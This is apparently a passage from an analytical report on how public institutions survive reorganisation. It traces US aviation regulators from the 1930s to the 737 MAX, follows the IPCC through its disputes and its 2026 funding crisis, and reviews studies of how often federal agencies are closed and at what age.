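On 6 May 1935, a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in fog in Missouri as its pilots tried to make an emergency landing. The crash killed five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The bureau's accident board blamed a government weather forecast and mistakes by the airline, as the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland of New York disagreed, reporting in June 1936 that the bureau's own navigation aids had malfunctioned.

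Neither the bureau nor Copeland's committee was neutral, since the bureau had an interest in blaming someone else and the committee was investigating the death of a colleague. The committee's public hearings began with five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the bureau, according to Time's *transport safety search*, and one Senate investigator charged that the bureau had economised "to a hazardous extent". The budget figures make that charge plausible, but Congress and the president's budget office had imposed the cuts. The pilots' union wanted an independent body to investigate accidents, and this dispute was a good argument for one, because outsiders had little reason to trust the bureau's report on the crash even if it was right.

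Five major crashes the next winter made December and January the "grimmest two months" in American flying history, according to Time's *Transport*. The bureau's director, Eugene Vidal, resigned in February 1937, and two more directors left over the next eighteen months.

### Independence for 22 months

Congress replaced the bureau partly because of the crashes and partly because of upheaval in the airmail system. In February 1934, President Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts because of evidence that companies and officials had arranged them without real competition. MacCracken, by then a private lawyer, spent ten days in jail for contempt in a case about the destruction of documents the Senate had demanded (U.S. Senate history of the inquiry). Army pilots took over the mail, and ten died in about a month. The airlines wanted more stable arrangements, and members of Congress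 introduced more than 30 bills on how to regulate the airlines. Congress would probably have created a new airline regulator even if Cutting had lived, but his death strengthened the case for independent accident investigation.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of June 1938 created an authority outside the Commerce Department. Its five members made safety rules and controlled fares and routes. A separate administrator ran the airways and encouraged civil aviation, so the dual mandate to promote and regulate aviation survived. A three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents and recommended ways to prevent more. The president could dismiss the administrator at will, but needed a legal reason to remove the authority's five members or anyone on the board.

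This arrangement lasted 22 months. After a five-month study by his budget office, Roosevelt proposed moving the authority back into the Commerce Department and abolishing the Air Safety Board (Roosevelt, 1940, *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*). He said that friction within the board had made the authority's problems worse, and that the board was "helpless" because it could recommend a rule but not make one. The five members who made the rules would also investigate accidents, and would be renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board. The administrator's organisation became the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA).

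Roosevelt's opponents called themselves a "lobby to save lives". They had a strong case, since a board that both writes the rules and investigates crashes may be slow to blame a bad rule. Roosevelt answered that such a board could also correct a bad rule sooner. The House voted against the plan, but blocking it required both chambers, and the Senate let it stand by 46 votes to 34.

Two months after the change, on 31 August 1940, an airliner crashed in Virginia and killed 25 people, including another senator. The crash ended 17 months in which domestic airlines had flown 1.4 billion passenger-miles without a death. The loss of the Air Safety Board probably didn't cause it. The new board's investigators thought that lightning had disabled the crew, and a change in who investigates crashes is unlikely to cause one within two months.

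### The system at fifteen

By 1941 the regulator had more work than ever, although Congress and the president had spent much of the previous decade arguing over its structure. The federal airways covered about 35,000 miles. The number of US pilots rose from 31,000 to more than 100,000 in the 18 months before the country entered the war, mostly because of a CAA training programme. In November the CAA began running airport control towers, and from December every American pilot and aircraft needed a federal certificate, even for flights within one state.

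The CAA also had a new centre in Houston to make inspectors apply the same standards. Its administrator, an army colonel, was its second in three years. Rohlfing (1942), in *Regulation of Aviation*, counted three types of regulation in a rather short time. The organisation chart alone would have made the system look unstable, but its licences, airways and control centres showed that it was growing quickly and working fairly well.

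### The Grand Canyon collision

The next rebuilding came after a shortage of money and controllers. Air traffic more than doubled in the decade after the war, but in fiscal 1954 the Eisenhower administration cut the CAA's budget to $115.9 million, its lowest since 1949, and eliminated 1,500 jobs. There were 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. In December 1955 a group advising the White House reported that the need for better traffic management was already critical.

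On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying under visual rules, which left the pilots to watch for other planes. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's budget for airway equipment rose from $16 million to $75 million in the fiscal year that began the next day, so officials had probably planned some of the increase before the collision. The agency's total budget roughly doubled over the following two years.

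After the collision, Congress created a temporary board in 1957 to modernise air traffic control. It created a new agency only after military jets hit two more airliners in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma introduced a bill for a Federal Aviation Agency the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

The new agency was independent of the Commerce Department. It took over the power to make safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board and, for the first time, controlled airspace for both military and civilian planes. It gained this authority within about two years of the Grand Canyon crash, but its predecessor, the CAA, had already begun one of the most useful reforms. In June 1958 the CAA opened five routes on which every plane had to follow controllers' instructions, even in clear weather.

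### New names, same inspectors

Each rebuilding changed the regulator's name, its parent or its powers, but none of them started the work again from nothing.

| New form | Main causes | What changed | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Air Commerce, 1934 | A name that did not fit its rank | The name | Staff, duties and parent department |
| Civil Aeronautics Authority, 1938 | Crashes and a fight over airline regulation | Independence, power over fares and routes, separate accident investigators | The bureau's staff, its seven regional offices and its recently revised rules |
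| Civil Aeronautics Board and CAA, 1940 | Friction and the president's wish for closer control | A return to the Commerce Department; one board for rules and investigations | The five-member board, field staff and certification methods |
| Federal Aviation Agency, 1958 | Midair collisions and poor coordination with the armed forces | Independence and control of all airspace | The CAA's staff and regional system |

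Some staff and most duties carried over when the regulator was rebuilt. Charles Stanton joined the Aeronautics Branch as an inspector in 1927, stayed through every change of name and became administrator of the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) in 1942. James Pyle, the last head of the CAA, became the first deputy head of its successor, the FAA, in 1958. Parks (2011) writes in *The first regulations* that the Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the commerce secretary almost the same tasks that the FAA carries out today.

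In 1940 Roosevelt abolished the independent board that investigated air accidents. In 1967 the government moved the Federal Aviation Agency into the new Department of Transportation, renamed it the Federal Aviation Administration and gave accident investigation to a National Transportation Safety Board. Congress did not make that board fully independent of the department until 1975.

### How much did regulation help?

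American airlines became several thousand times safer. The table gives approximate passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. A plane carrying 100 people for 1,000 miles adds 100,000 passenger-miles.

| Year | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 28 |
| 1936 | 10 |
| 1940 | 3 |
| 1950 | 1 |
| 1956 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.05 |
| 2025 | 0.005 |

The figures up to 1956 are for domestic airlines, and the last two cover all American airlines except small commuter planes. Airlines flew so little in the 1920s that one crash could change the rate enormously. Single years are still misleading. Almost all of the 2025 figure comes from one collision in January between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. In the previous sixteen years, no accident on an American airliner had killed more than one passenger.

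Much of the improvement came from better machines. Airlines replaced wooden wings with metal ones, piston engines with far more reliable jets, and maps and bonfires with radio and radar. The regulator was not responsible for the jet engine, but it built and ran many of the navigation aids, and it required airlines to adopt practices that some might have put off, such as carrying a copilot. From 1933 it made every pilot on scheduled interstate passenger flights prove they could fly by instruments alone.

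The branch could also restrict a whole type of plane after a single crash. When a TWA airliner crashed in Kansas in March 1931 and killed the football coach Knute Rockne, investigators found defects in the construction of its wing. The branch took the model out of passenger service and later required expensive inspections. The public had also lost confidence in the plane, so airlines had a commercial reason to stop flying it.

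The same agency licenses private pilots and certifies their planes, yet private flying still kills hundreds of Americans in a typical year. Basic licensing is therefore not enough to explain the airlines' safety record. Airlines also have two professional pilots, better equipment, stricter rules and a lot of business to lose. Because airlines differ in all these ways at once, the comparison cannot show how much the stricter rules contribute.

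The reorganisations did not prevent progress, however much or little regulation contributed to it. The death rate fell by about 90% between 1930 and 1940, when three of the four reorganisations took place. It might have fallen further under a more stable regulator, particularly if Congress had not cut beacons and inspectors in 1933.

### ValuJet and the duty to promote

The dual mandate lasted for seventy years. On 11 May 1996, a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. A contractor had packed old oxygen generators without safety caps, and they ignited in the cargo hold. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended fire protection for such holds in 1988, but the FAA had not required it. In February 1996, FAA staff had suggested that ValuJet might need to requalify for its operating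 certificate.

After the crash, officials first assured the public that ValuJet was safe, then grounded it in June. Critics said that an agency with a duty to promote aviation had been too reluctant to act against a successful new airline. In October, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority. This mandate shift was mainly on paper, since the law still required the FAA to encourage civil aviation. The legislators who settled its wording said they wanted to address the appearance of a conflict, not change the agency's functions. If promotion had distorted the FAA's judgment, the cause was probably its long working relationship with the industry, which changing the statute could not remove.

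### When the manufacturer inspects itself

The next major failure came from delegation, which had survived every rebuilding of the regulator. The regulator had always relied on outsiders, starting with doctors in 1927. In 1933 it let engine makers run their own endurance tests, and in 1940 it authorised private examiners to test pilots, while its inspectors checked a sample. The practice spread further because of the war. Delegation let a fairly small staff supervise a huge industry, and manufacturers often understood a new design better than any government engineer could.

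Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, Boeing chose and managed many of the employees who certified its planes on the agency's behalf. They helped to approve the 737 MAX, which had new software to push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn about the change. Pilots' manuals did not mention the software.

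In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and several foreign regulators grounded the plane before the FAA did.

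Those crashes are strong evidence against letting the manufacturer judge which changes the regulator needs to know about, but weaker evidence against delegation in general, because airlines had achieved an excellent safety record while relying on it. A December 2020 law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that could cause a crash. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not put its bolts back. The FAA then limited Boeing's production, but in September 2025 let it resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own planes. In 2026, manufacturers were still doing much of the certification work under FAA supervision.

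### Two replacements abroad

International aviation bodies have also changed their form while keeping much of their technical work. A treaty signed in Paris in 1919 created the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which set common rules for aircraft and pilots. The United States never ratified the treaty. Representatives of 52 countries agreed on a new treaty in Chicago in 1944, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced ICAN in 1947. The new body had American support and many more members. Its first secretary general, Albert Roper, had held the same post at ICAN, and its early technical standards drew on the older commission's.

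Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, which began in 1970, had a different weakness. National regulators used it to write common safety requirements, but it could not legally impose them, so each country had to adopt and apply them itself. In 2002 the European Union created the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which could certify a design for every member country. EASA based its own rules on the common requirements and kept the number 25 for the code covering large airliners. The older body closed in 2009.

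In both cases governments wanted wider membership or stronger legal authority, and had no reason to discard rules that worked. They also had a practical reason for continuity, as did the United States. Thousands of pilots and planes were flying on certificates from the old body, and a successor that refused to recognise them would have had to ground the planes until it had reinspected them all.

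## How did the IPCC outlast the loss of a task and attacks on its reports?

Unlike the aviation regulators, the IPCC has never issued certificates that governments would find hard to discard. It doesn't license, inspect or do research of its own, and governments are free to ignore its reports. In its first fifteen years, it lost the job of preparing a climate treaty, its authors were publicly accused of corrupting peer review, and its members voted out their chair after the United States stopped supporting him.

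### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring the largest rise in global temperature in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), wanted a climate treaty. He had just led talks on a convention to protect the ozone layer, and he wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action.

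UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions first set up an advisory group of six experts. It had no budget and didn't report to any government. According to Agrawala's *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997), one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995, so he knew its procedures well but was not a detached judge of them.

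Tolba's letter divided Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to settle the disputed science first. The Energy Department objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive action. They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, with governments as its members. This answered the Energy Department's objection, gave the White House more time, and kept a treaty possible.

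Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's 2022 book on the panel, adds that the United States probably also wanted more control over any decision to cut emissions. No earlier assessment on this scale had involved governments so closely. Developing countries liked the idea for a different reason. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chair, said that many of them didn't trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

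No focusing event created the panel. WMO's executive council asked for it a year before the hot summer of 1988 and that June's conference in Toronto, to which people often trace it. The panel first met in Geneva in November 1988, with resolutions of two UN bodies as its legal basis. It had three working groups: one on the science of climate change under a British chair, one on its impacts under a Soviet chair, and one on possible responses under an American chair.

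### How the panel writes a report

The panel's procedure, which later proposals for scientific panels on AI have partly copied, starts with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and governments amend and approve it. Governments and other organisations then nominate authors. The panel's bureau, a group of scientists elected by the governments, chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise and tries to include people from every region. The panel doesn't pay the authors.

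The authors write a first draft for other experts to review, then send a second draft to both experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. For the fifth assessment, which the panel completed in 2014, about 2,000 expert reviewers sent more than 140,000 comments to a team of over 830 lead authors and review editors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*.

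Government delegates then meet the authors to approve a short summary for policymakers, line by line. A sentence goes in only if no government maintains an objection, and the authors can reject wording that their chapters don't support. The delegates accept the long chapters as a whole.

This rule favours cautious sentences. If each of 194 governments independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of objecting to a sentence, the chance that none would object would be about 14%. Delegates therefore spend much of their time looking for words that everyone can accept. The draft summary of the second assessment called the human influence on climate "appreciable". In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the delegates settled on "discernible", which Bolin had suggested.

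Agrawala proposed letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not delay it, but the panel still works by consensus. Consensus weakens the tone of the findings but makes them harder for a government to disown, because its own delegates have agreed to every line.

### The first report and the loss of the treaty

Few of these rules existed when the panel wrote its first report. The science group reviewed its chapters much as a journal would. The group on responses was mostly lawyers and negotiators, and the bureau didn't require any review of its work. The final session, in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, finished a day late at four in the morning. A British diplomat recalled that most delegates had left their seats by then and were shouting at each other on the podium.

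The report was still influential, mainly because the science group concluded that, without controls on emissions, the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the previous 10,000 years.

The UN General Assembly had also asked WMO and UNEP to recommend, through the panel, what a climate convention should contain, and the panel's working group on responses was discussing this. Tolba hoped that a small group of experts could prepare a treaty quietly, as a similar group had done for ozone. But Brazil and Mexico distrusted the panel, which had involved few developing countries in its first report. They also saw climate change as a question of economic development and wanted a political body to handle it.

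On 21 December 1990, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), a resolution that put the treaty talks under a separate Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee. This shifted the IPCC's mandate, because the panel lost its part in drafting the treaty, though it kept its name, chair and parent organisations.

The IPCC reorganised after governments signed the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The group on impacts also took on the technical options for responding to climate change, and the group on responses became a group on economics. Each group now had one leader from a developed country and one from a developing country. In June 1993 the panel adopted two rounds of review for all three groups and made line-by-line approval of summaries a formal rule.

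### The panel at three

In November 1991 the IPCC had one famous report, a respected chair and a tiny staff. It had lost its most powerful task eleven months earlier. It was preparing a short update for the treaty negotiators, who might not need the panel once they had a convention with its own scientific advisers. The six-member advisory group that preceded the IPCC had already stopped meeting.

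The panel stayed active after Rio, even though the convention later got its own scientific body. A sensible observer might have forecast that the panel would finish its update, help the negotiators until Rio and then slowly fade. But there were some signs that it would last. Bolin addressed every session of the negotiating committee, and more governments were taking part in the panel. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, attended its first session in 1988. The number reached 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995.

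### Two disputes over the second report

The first serious trouble came when the economists, estimating the damage from climate change, valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Economists often base such values on what people can pay to reduce a risk, so the values are lower for poorer people. In July 1995 governments refused to approve the working group's report, which had never happened to the panel before. Agrawala blames a gap in the review rules that let a writing team ignore critical comments without anyone having the power to stop it.

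The better-known dispute was about chapter 8 of the science report, on whether people had already changed the climate. Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who led the chapter's authors, revised it after the Madrid meeting and before publication. In a June 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who had not taken part in the assessment, accused them of a "major deception". He said they had changed or removed more than 15 passages after the scientists had accepted the text. One was a statement that no study had yet shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that included fossil-fuel companies, had made similar charges.

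Santer and about 40 colleagues replied in the same newspaper later that month. They explained that they had changed the chapter in response to comments from governments and other reviewers, as the panel expected them to, and that the published version still discussed the uncertainties at length. They had also dropped a concluding summary because no other chapter had one.

The authors had the better scientific case, because their revised text was still cautious and later research found stronger evidence of human influence. But Seitz's complaint exposed a gap in the rules, which were unclear about whether authors could change a chapter after governments had accepted it. In 1999 the panel revised the rules to limit late changes to minor edits and those needed to make a chapter consistent with the approved summary. It also introduced the review editors, a change that dealt with the weakness Agrawala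 had noticed in the economists' report.

### The panel at fifteen

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who had worked at NASA and the White House, succeeded Bolin in 1997. He spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In early 2001 ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The Bush administration declined to nominate him for a second term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri won the election in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49. Al Gore, the former vice-president, called him the "let's drag our feet" candidate.

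In 2003 the IPCC had a new chair whom its critics distrusted, and the American government had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit emissions. Yet the panel's third assessment, published in 2001, had gone further than the second. It concluded that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. When the Bush administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check, the academy's committee agreed that the conclusion accurately reflected scientific opinion.

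Watson's removal does not seem to have softened the panel's conclusions. In 2007, under Pachauri, its authors raised their assessment from "likely" (defined as a chance of at least 66%) to "very likely" (more than 90%). That October the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore. A chair can set the tone and speak in public, but hundreds of authors write the chapters and governments approve the summaries, so replacing one person had limited effect.

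### Did losing the treaty help?

The case for the narrower mandate is that scientists who also help draft a treaty have a reason to shade their findings, or at least appear to. After 1990 the panel's authors could say that someone else was negotiating. They avoided recommending policies or deciding which research should be funded, and the panel's managers told Agrawala that this was the only way to protect its scientific credibility.

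The negotiators evidently still found the panel useful. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the negotiating committee, said that the 1992 convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees, so his testimony deserves a little less weight, although Agrawala treats him as a witness with no stake in the panel. He was also partly praising work that the panel later lost, its early discussion of treaty terms, which he thought had saved the negotiators from starting from nothing.

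Skodvin suggests another benefit of that early work. Before 1991 governments had nowhere else to argue about climate policy, so the group on responses gave them a place to do it and may have kept those arguments out of the science group. If so, the panel benefited from having a political group in its first two years and from losing it once another forum existed, and the timing of the change may have mattered as much as the change itself.

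Some critics told Agrawala that the panel's neutrality, specifically its refusal to recommend policies, made it less useful than it could have been. According to Hughes, who also contributed to De Pryck and Hulme's book, the political scientist Peter Haas objects instead that the panel was an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists and over a diplomatic process that had moved too fast. On that view, moving the treaty talks elsewhere did not free the scientists from government control, because governments still approved every line of the summaries.

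In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who then chaired the negotiating committee, also complained about the panel's timing. A workshop that the negotiators needed by August had slipped to October, and he said the panel suffered from a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome" because it had helped to create the convention but would not feed it. The panel responded by producing shorter reports on request. It delivered one in time for the first conference of the convention's members in March 1995, and began writing technical papers that took about six months.

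Separation from the treaty talks probably helped the panel's credibility, but it did not protect the panel from attack. The dispute over chapter 8 broke out more than five years after the talks had moved, and it concerned physical science, the subject furthest from the bargaining. Oil companies and exporters attacked the panel because its findings could affect their business, regardless of who was writing the treaty.

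### The glacier error

The panel's most embarrassing mistake was a statement in its 2007 report on impacts that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication. The panel expressed regret in January 2010, a few weeks after Pachauri dismissed a critical Indian study of the glaciers as "voodoo science".

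The panel and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the panel's management had not kept up with its size. On the glaciers, the committee found that the authors had not properly considered some of the reviewers' comments, and that the review editors had failed in their job of making sure they did.

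The panel adopted many of the committee's recommendations over the next two years. It created an executive committee to act between full sessions, a policy on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. It also tightened its rules on sources from outside scientific journals. It limited future chairs to one term, but Pachauri, already in his second, stayed until 2015. The panel did not appoint the executive director Shapiro's committee had wanted.

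The mistaken glacier date was one sentence in a report of nearly a thousand pages, and it was not in the summary that governments had approved. Missing it was still a serious failure of the review system, particularly because Agrawala had described the same weakness thirteen years earlier.

### Forecasts, agreements and emissions

The panel's forecasts can be checked against events. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions grew without controls, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, at the low end of that range. Much of the gap arose because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed.

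Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues tested the underlying method in a 2020 paper, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including several from the panel's reports, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and the number rose to 14 after they adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Climate models can't predict how much coal people will burn, so the second comparison is the better test of the science. It suggests that the panel was reporting sound research, mostly produced by other scientists.

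Governments have used the reports in every major climate agreement. The first helped bring about the 1992 convention, and the second gave American negotiators an argument for binding targets before Kyoto. At the 2015 Paris conference, governments asked the panel to study the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The panel reported in 2018 that limiting warming to that level would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. The following year, Britain put a 2050 net-zero target for all greenhouse gases into law.

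The IPCC has survived and done its assigned job well, but the problem it studies has grown worse. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. This doesn't show that the panel had no effect, because emissions might have risen faster without it. But it never had the power to cut them, and a government that approves every line of a summary can still build coal plants.

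### The American withdrawal and the seventh assessment

The panel may now be in its worst crisis. The United States, long one of its largest donors, missed the panel's session in China in early 2025 (Gourlay, 2025, *IPCC's next assessment report stuck after contentious talks, including on carbon removals*). In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave the panel, the climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. By March the panel's budget was under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026).

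The IPCC's members also can't agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. In October 2026, at a session in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting with no timeline and no budget for the rest of the assessment. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a "serious funding crisis".

The quarrel is over whether to finish all three working-group reports before the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want to meet that deadline. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, which they say would allow careful reviews and wider participation (Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026)). Ministers from more than 30 countries blamed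 the delay on governments with "entrenched interests" in fossil fuels.

That charge is plausible for Saudi Arabia and Russia but less so for Kenya, and the concern about participation is as old as the panel. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that the delegates considered. Two would have finished all three reports by October 2028, and the others would have left one or two of them until 2029. Under all four, only the science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The fastest timetable would still deliver the reports on impacts and emissions cuts in time for the final political talks.

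The members met again online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027, which removed the immediate danger that work would stop. They deferred talks on the timeline to a session in Singapore in March. According to Climate Home News, as relayed by UA.News, they also postponed funding for some of the meetings where authors prepare the main reports. Skea called the agreement an encouraging sign of the panel's resilience. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on science, calling the panel's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

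## How often do public agencies die, and what do the failures look like?

The IAEA, the NRC, the FAA and the IPCC all survived, so they cannot show how often governments close agencies or what closed agencies looked like in their early years. Political scientists who have counted closures of American agencies have found rates from about 15% to nearly 60%.

### Two counts of American agencies

For a long time, most scholars thought that government agencies hardly ever died. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked whether 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, had died in a period that included the Depression and a world war.

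*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It lists 426 federal agencies created since 1946, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Much of the gap comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman took two snapshots fifty years apart, so an agency that opened after the first and closed before the second appears in neither. The Works Progress Administration, which employed millions during the Depression, opened in 1935 and closed in 1943, so it could not have counted as a death. Many of the agencies in the 1923 snapshot had also survived their early years by then. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased.

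He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. Part of the difference may also be real. Lewis notes that Congress created a larger share of the older agencies by statute, and he finds that such agencies last longer.

Lewis's list excludes advisory bodies, research and educational institutions, and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. A small AI testing center inside a measurement laboratory might have been excluded on two of those grounds. His 59% is therefore a base rate for ordinary administrative agencies, and applying it to the AI institutes assumes that small technical bodies die about as often.

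Other research supports his view that agencies do die. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die and expected private firms to have the highest rates, but the American federal government had the highest average. An agency's death tends to be less serious than a firm's, though, because a closed agency often hands its staff and duties to another one, while a bankrupt firm usually stops work.

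### What counts as a death?

Lewis counts an agency as dead if the government eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone doesn't count, and neither does moving an agency whole into a larger one.

By this rule, the Atomic Energy Commission died when Congress split it up, although its reactor regulators carried on at the NRC. The Civil Aeronautics Authority died in Roosevelt's reorganisation of 1940. Lewis acknowledges that governments rarely give up a function once a law has assigned it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a board in the Transportation Department to do the remaining work. So his figure measures how often agencies lose their separate identity, and it is much higher than the rate at which their work ends.

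Under Lewis's rule, the American AI institute survived June 2025 because it stayed inside NIST, although its name and some of its duties changed. His test for a new agency is looser, requiring only a new name and different functions, so the renamed center could count as a new body that opened that month even though the old one never died.

Lewis argues that an agency's loss of identity still matters, because its place in government affects how much control politicians have over it. An inspector who does the same job under a new department may answer to people who want different results.

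### How the risk changes with age

A hazard rate is the chance that an agency will close in a given year if it has lasted until then. The figures below are invented.

| Year of life | Open at the start | Close during the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 98 | 6 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 92 | 6 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 86 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 82 | 3 | 3.7% |

Six of the 100 agencies close in their second year and six in their third, but the risk of closing is higher in the third year because fewer agencies are left. In all, 21 close within five years. Fourteen of those closures happen in the first three years, and an agency that survives that long has a 4.7% risk of closing in its fourth year.

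This method also includes agencies that are still open when a study ends. An agency founded in 1995 contributes only its first few years to Lewis's data, and nobody has to guess when it will close. A simple percentage counts it as a survivor, although it has barely had time to fail.

Scholars used to disagree about how an agency's risk of dying changes with age. Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, thought the risk was highest at birth and fell as an agency gained allies. Theories of agency design implied that the risk starts low and rises, because the coalition that creates an agency protects it at first but later breaks up.

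Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed rises and then falls as it ages. Politicians seldom hear about an agency unless something has gone wrong, and closing one is expensive and hard to undo, so a sensible politician waits for enough bad news before acting. Few agencies should close in their first year, when politicians have had little to learn from. The risk should rise as politicians learn which agencies are bad, then fall because the survivors are mostly agencies they have come to trust.

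They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, after removing temporary bodies and correcting some entries. The risk of closing did rise and then fall. Other things being equal, an agency in its fifth year had about twice the odds of closing that it had in its first. The exact peak is uncertain, because the paper gives it as five years in its summary and twelve in its conclusion, while its year-by-year estimates show almost the same risk in the second and fifth years. The evidence for the early rise is also weak, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the first and fifth years about one time in ten. The later fall is clearer, as the estimated risks at thirteen and fourteen years were well below the risk at five.

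A three-year-old agency is therefore probably in or near the years when it is most likely to die. This resembles the "liability of adolescence" in new firms, although an agency loses the benefit of the doubt rather than running out of money.

The same data give a rough base rate for agencies surviving from age three to age fifteen. Carpenter and Lewis recorded 227 closures over about 6,300 agency-years (one agency observed for one year is one agency-year), so the average closure rate was about 3.6% a year.

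chance of lasting twelve more years = (1 − 0.036)¹² ≈ 0.64

This calculation assumes an average agency and the same risk every year, and the second assumption is not quite right. It is still a better starting point than the record of four famous agencies that all survived. Carpenter and Lewis list a median survival time of 12 years, while a constant 3.6% annual risk would imply about 19. Their median probably treats agencies still open in 1997 as if they had closed that year, which would make it too low.

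### Which agencies do governments close?

Politics affects an agency's chances more than its size does. The table gives estimates from Lewis, each with the other factors held constant.

| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of closing |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half the risk of one created by executive action |
| The president belongs to a different party from the one who was in office at its founding | 67% higher |
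| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| One party had full control at the founding and the other has it now | 236% higher |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget, a rough sign of size | No clear effect |

Failure also affects whether an agency survives, but politicians judge it through their party loyalties. In the early 1950s, Republicans and Democrats agreed that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, had let outsiders influence its loans, but Democrats wanted to reorganise it and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

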